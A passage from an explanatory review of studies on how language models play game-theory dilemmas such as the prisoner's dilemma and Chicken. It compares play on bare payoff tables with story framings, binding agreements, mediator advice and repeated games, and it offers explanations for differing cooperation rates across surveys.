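| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 0 |

How a model plays on the bare payoff tables barely predicts how it plays in the stories. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast look identical on the tables but are at opposite ends of the range in the stories. Newer models also don't come steadily closer to the classical prediction, since GPT-5.2 cooperated 59 per cent of the time and GPT-5.1 only 44 per cent.

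Failure to recognise the dilemma does not explain the models' cooperation. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly named the type of game 91 per cent of the time and found the equilibrium 87 per cent of the time. In the written reasoning of four models, arguments about maximising one's own payoff were 27 percentage points less common when the game ended in the best joint outcome, and arguments about total welfare were 21 points more common. A judge model flagged only 9 of 2,666 reasoning samples as suggesting that the model thought it was being tested.

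If these models care about the bystanders in the stories, the numbers attached to the stories aren't their real payoffs. But then the theory can't be used to predict their choices until somebody works out what they value, and the bare tables don't show that. The models were also advising a character in the story, and they might choose differently if they were acting for themselves or for a client who wanted to win.

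#### Changing the rules inside the stories

Cobben and colleagues also tested whether theory predicts changes in play by adding new rules to the stories for six of the models. In one version, a binding agreement commits the other side to the cooperative action. Unlike the contracts in Tewolde and colleagues' study, this agreement leaves the model's own payoffs unchanged, so defection is still dominant in the prisoner's dilemma and theory predicts no improvement there. Across all six kinds of game, the share of best joint outcomes rose by only 3 percentage points.

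In Chicken, the same agreement raised crashes from 6 to 38 per cent of games, as best response predicts. A player who knows that the other will swerve does best to drive straight on. Both copies received this assurance, and both often drove on. A non-binding message with the same content raised crashes to 26 per cent.

Theory's predictions were much less accurate for a mediator who only gives advice. A recommendation doesn't change any payoffs, and Tewolde and colleagues list this kind of advice among the rules that can't resolve a social dilemma. Yet it raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points, to about 93 per cent. Some of this increase is expected, since advice helps players who only need to agree on an option. But prisoner's dilemmas make up almost a third of the scenarios, and the overall share couldn't have risen so high unless the models cooperated more in those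 too. The models may have treated the recommendation of "a respected independent mediator" as an instruction.

#### Surveys that find high cooperation

The models Tewolde and colleagues tested almost always defected in single rounds, while Affonso's survey found that frontier Claude models cooperated around 70 per cent of the time. Differences in setup may help explain the gap. Tewolde and colleagues asked models to score as many points as possible in one round, whereas Affonso's games mostly lasted ten rounds and the prompts stated no aim.

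In their own data, the same six models, with the same payoffs and instruction to maximise points, cooperated about 10 per cent of the time in a single prisoner's dilemma and 77 per cent of the time when it was repeated. The 77 per cent rate is higher than any model's overall rate in Affonso's survey. Since these models mostly defected in the single game, a high rate of cooperation in a repeated game doesn't imply that a model is generous or that it has failed to see the case for defecting.

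Other high cooperation rates have different explanations. The chat models that cooperated in single rounds in 2025 were older and were given no aim, and Claude Opus 4.5's 98 per cent comes from stories in which other people's welfare was at stake. Of these explanations, the effect of the aim is the least certain. Researchers could test it directly by giving one recent model the same single-round dilemma with and without the instruction to maximise its points.
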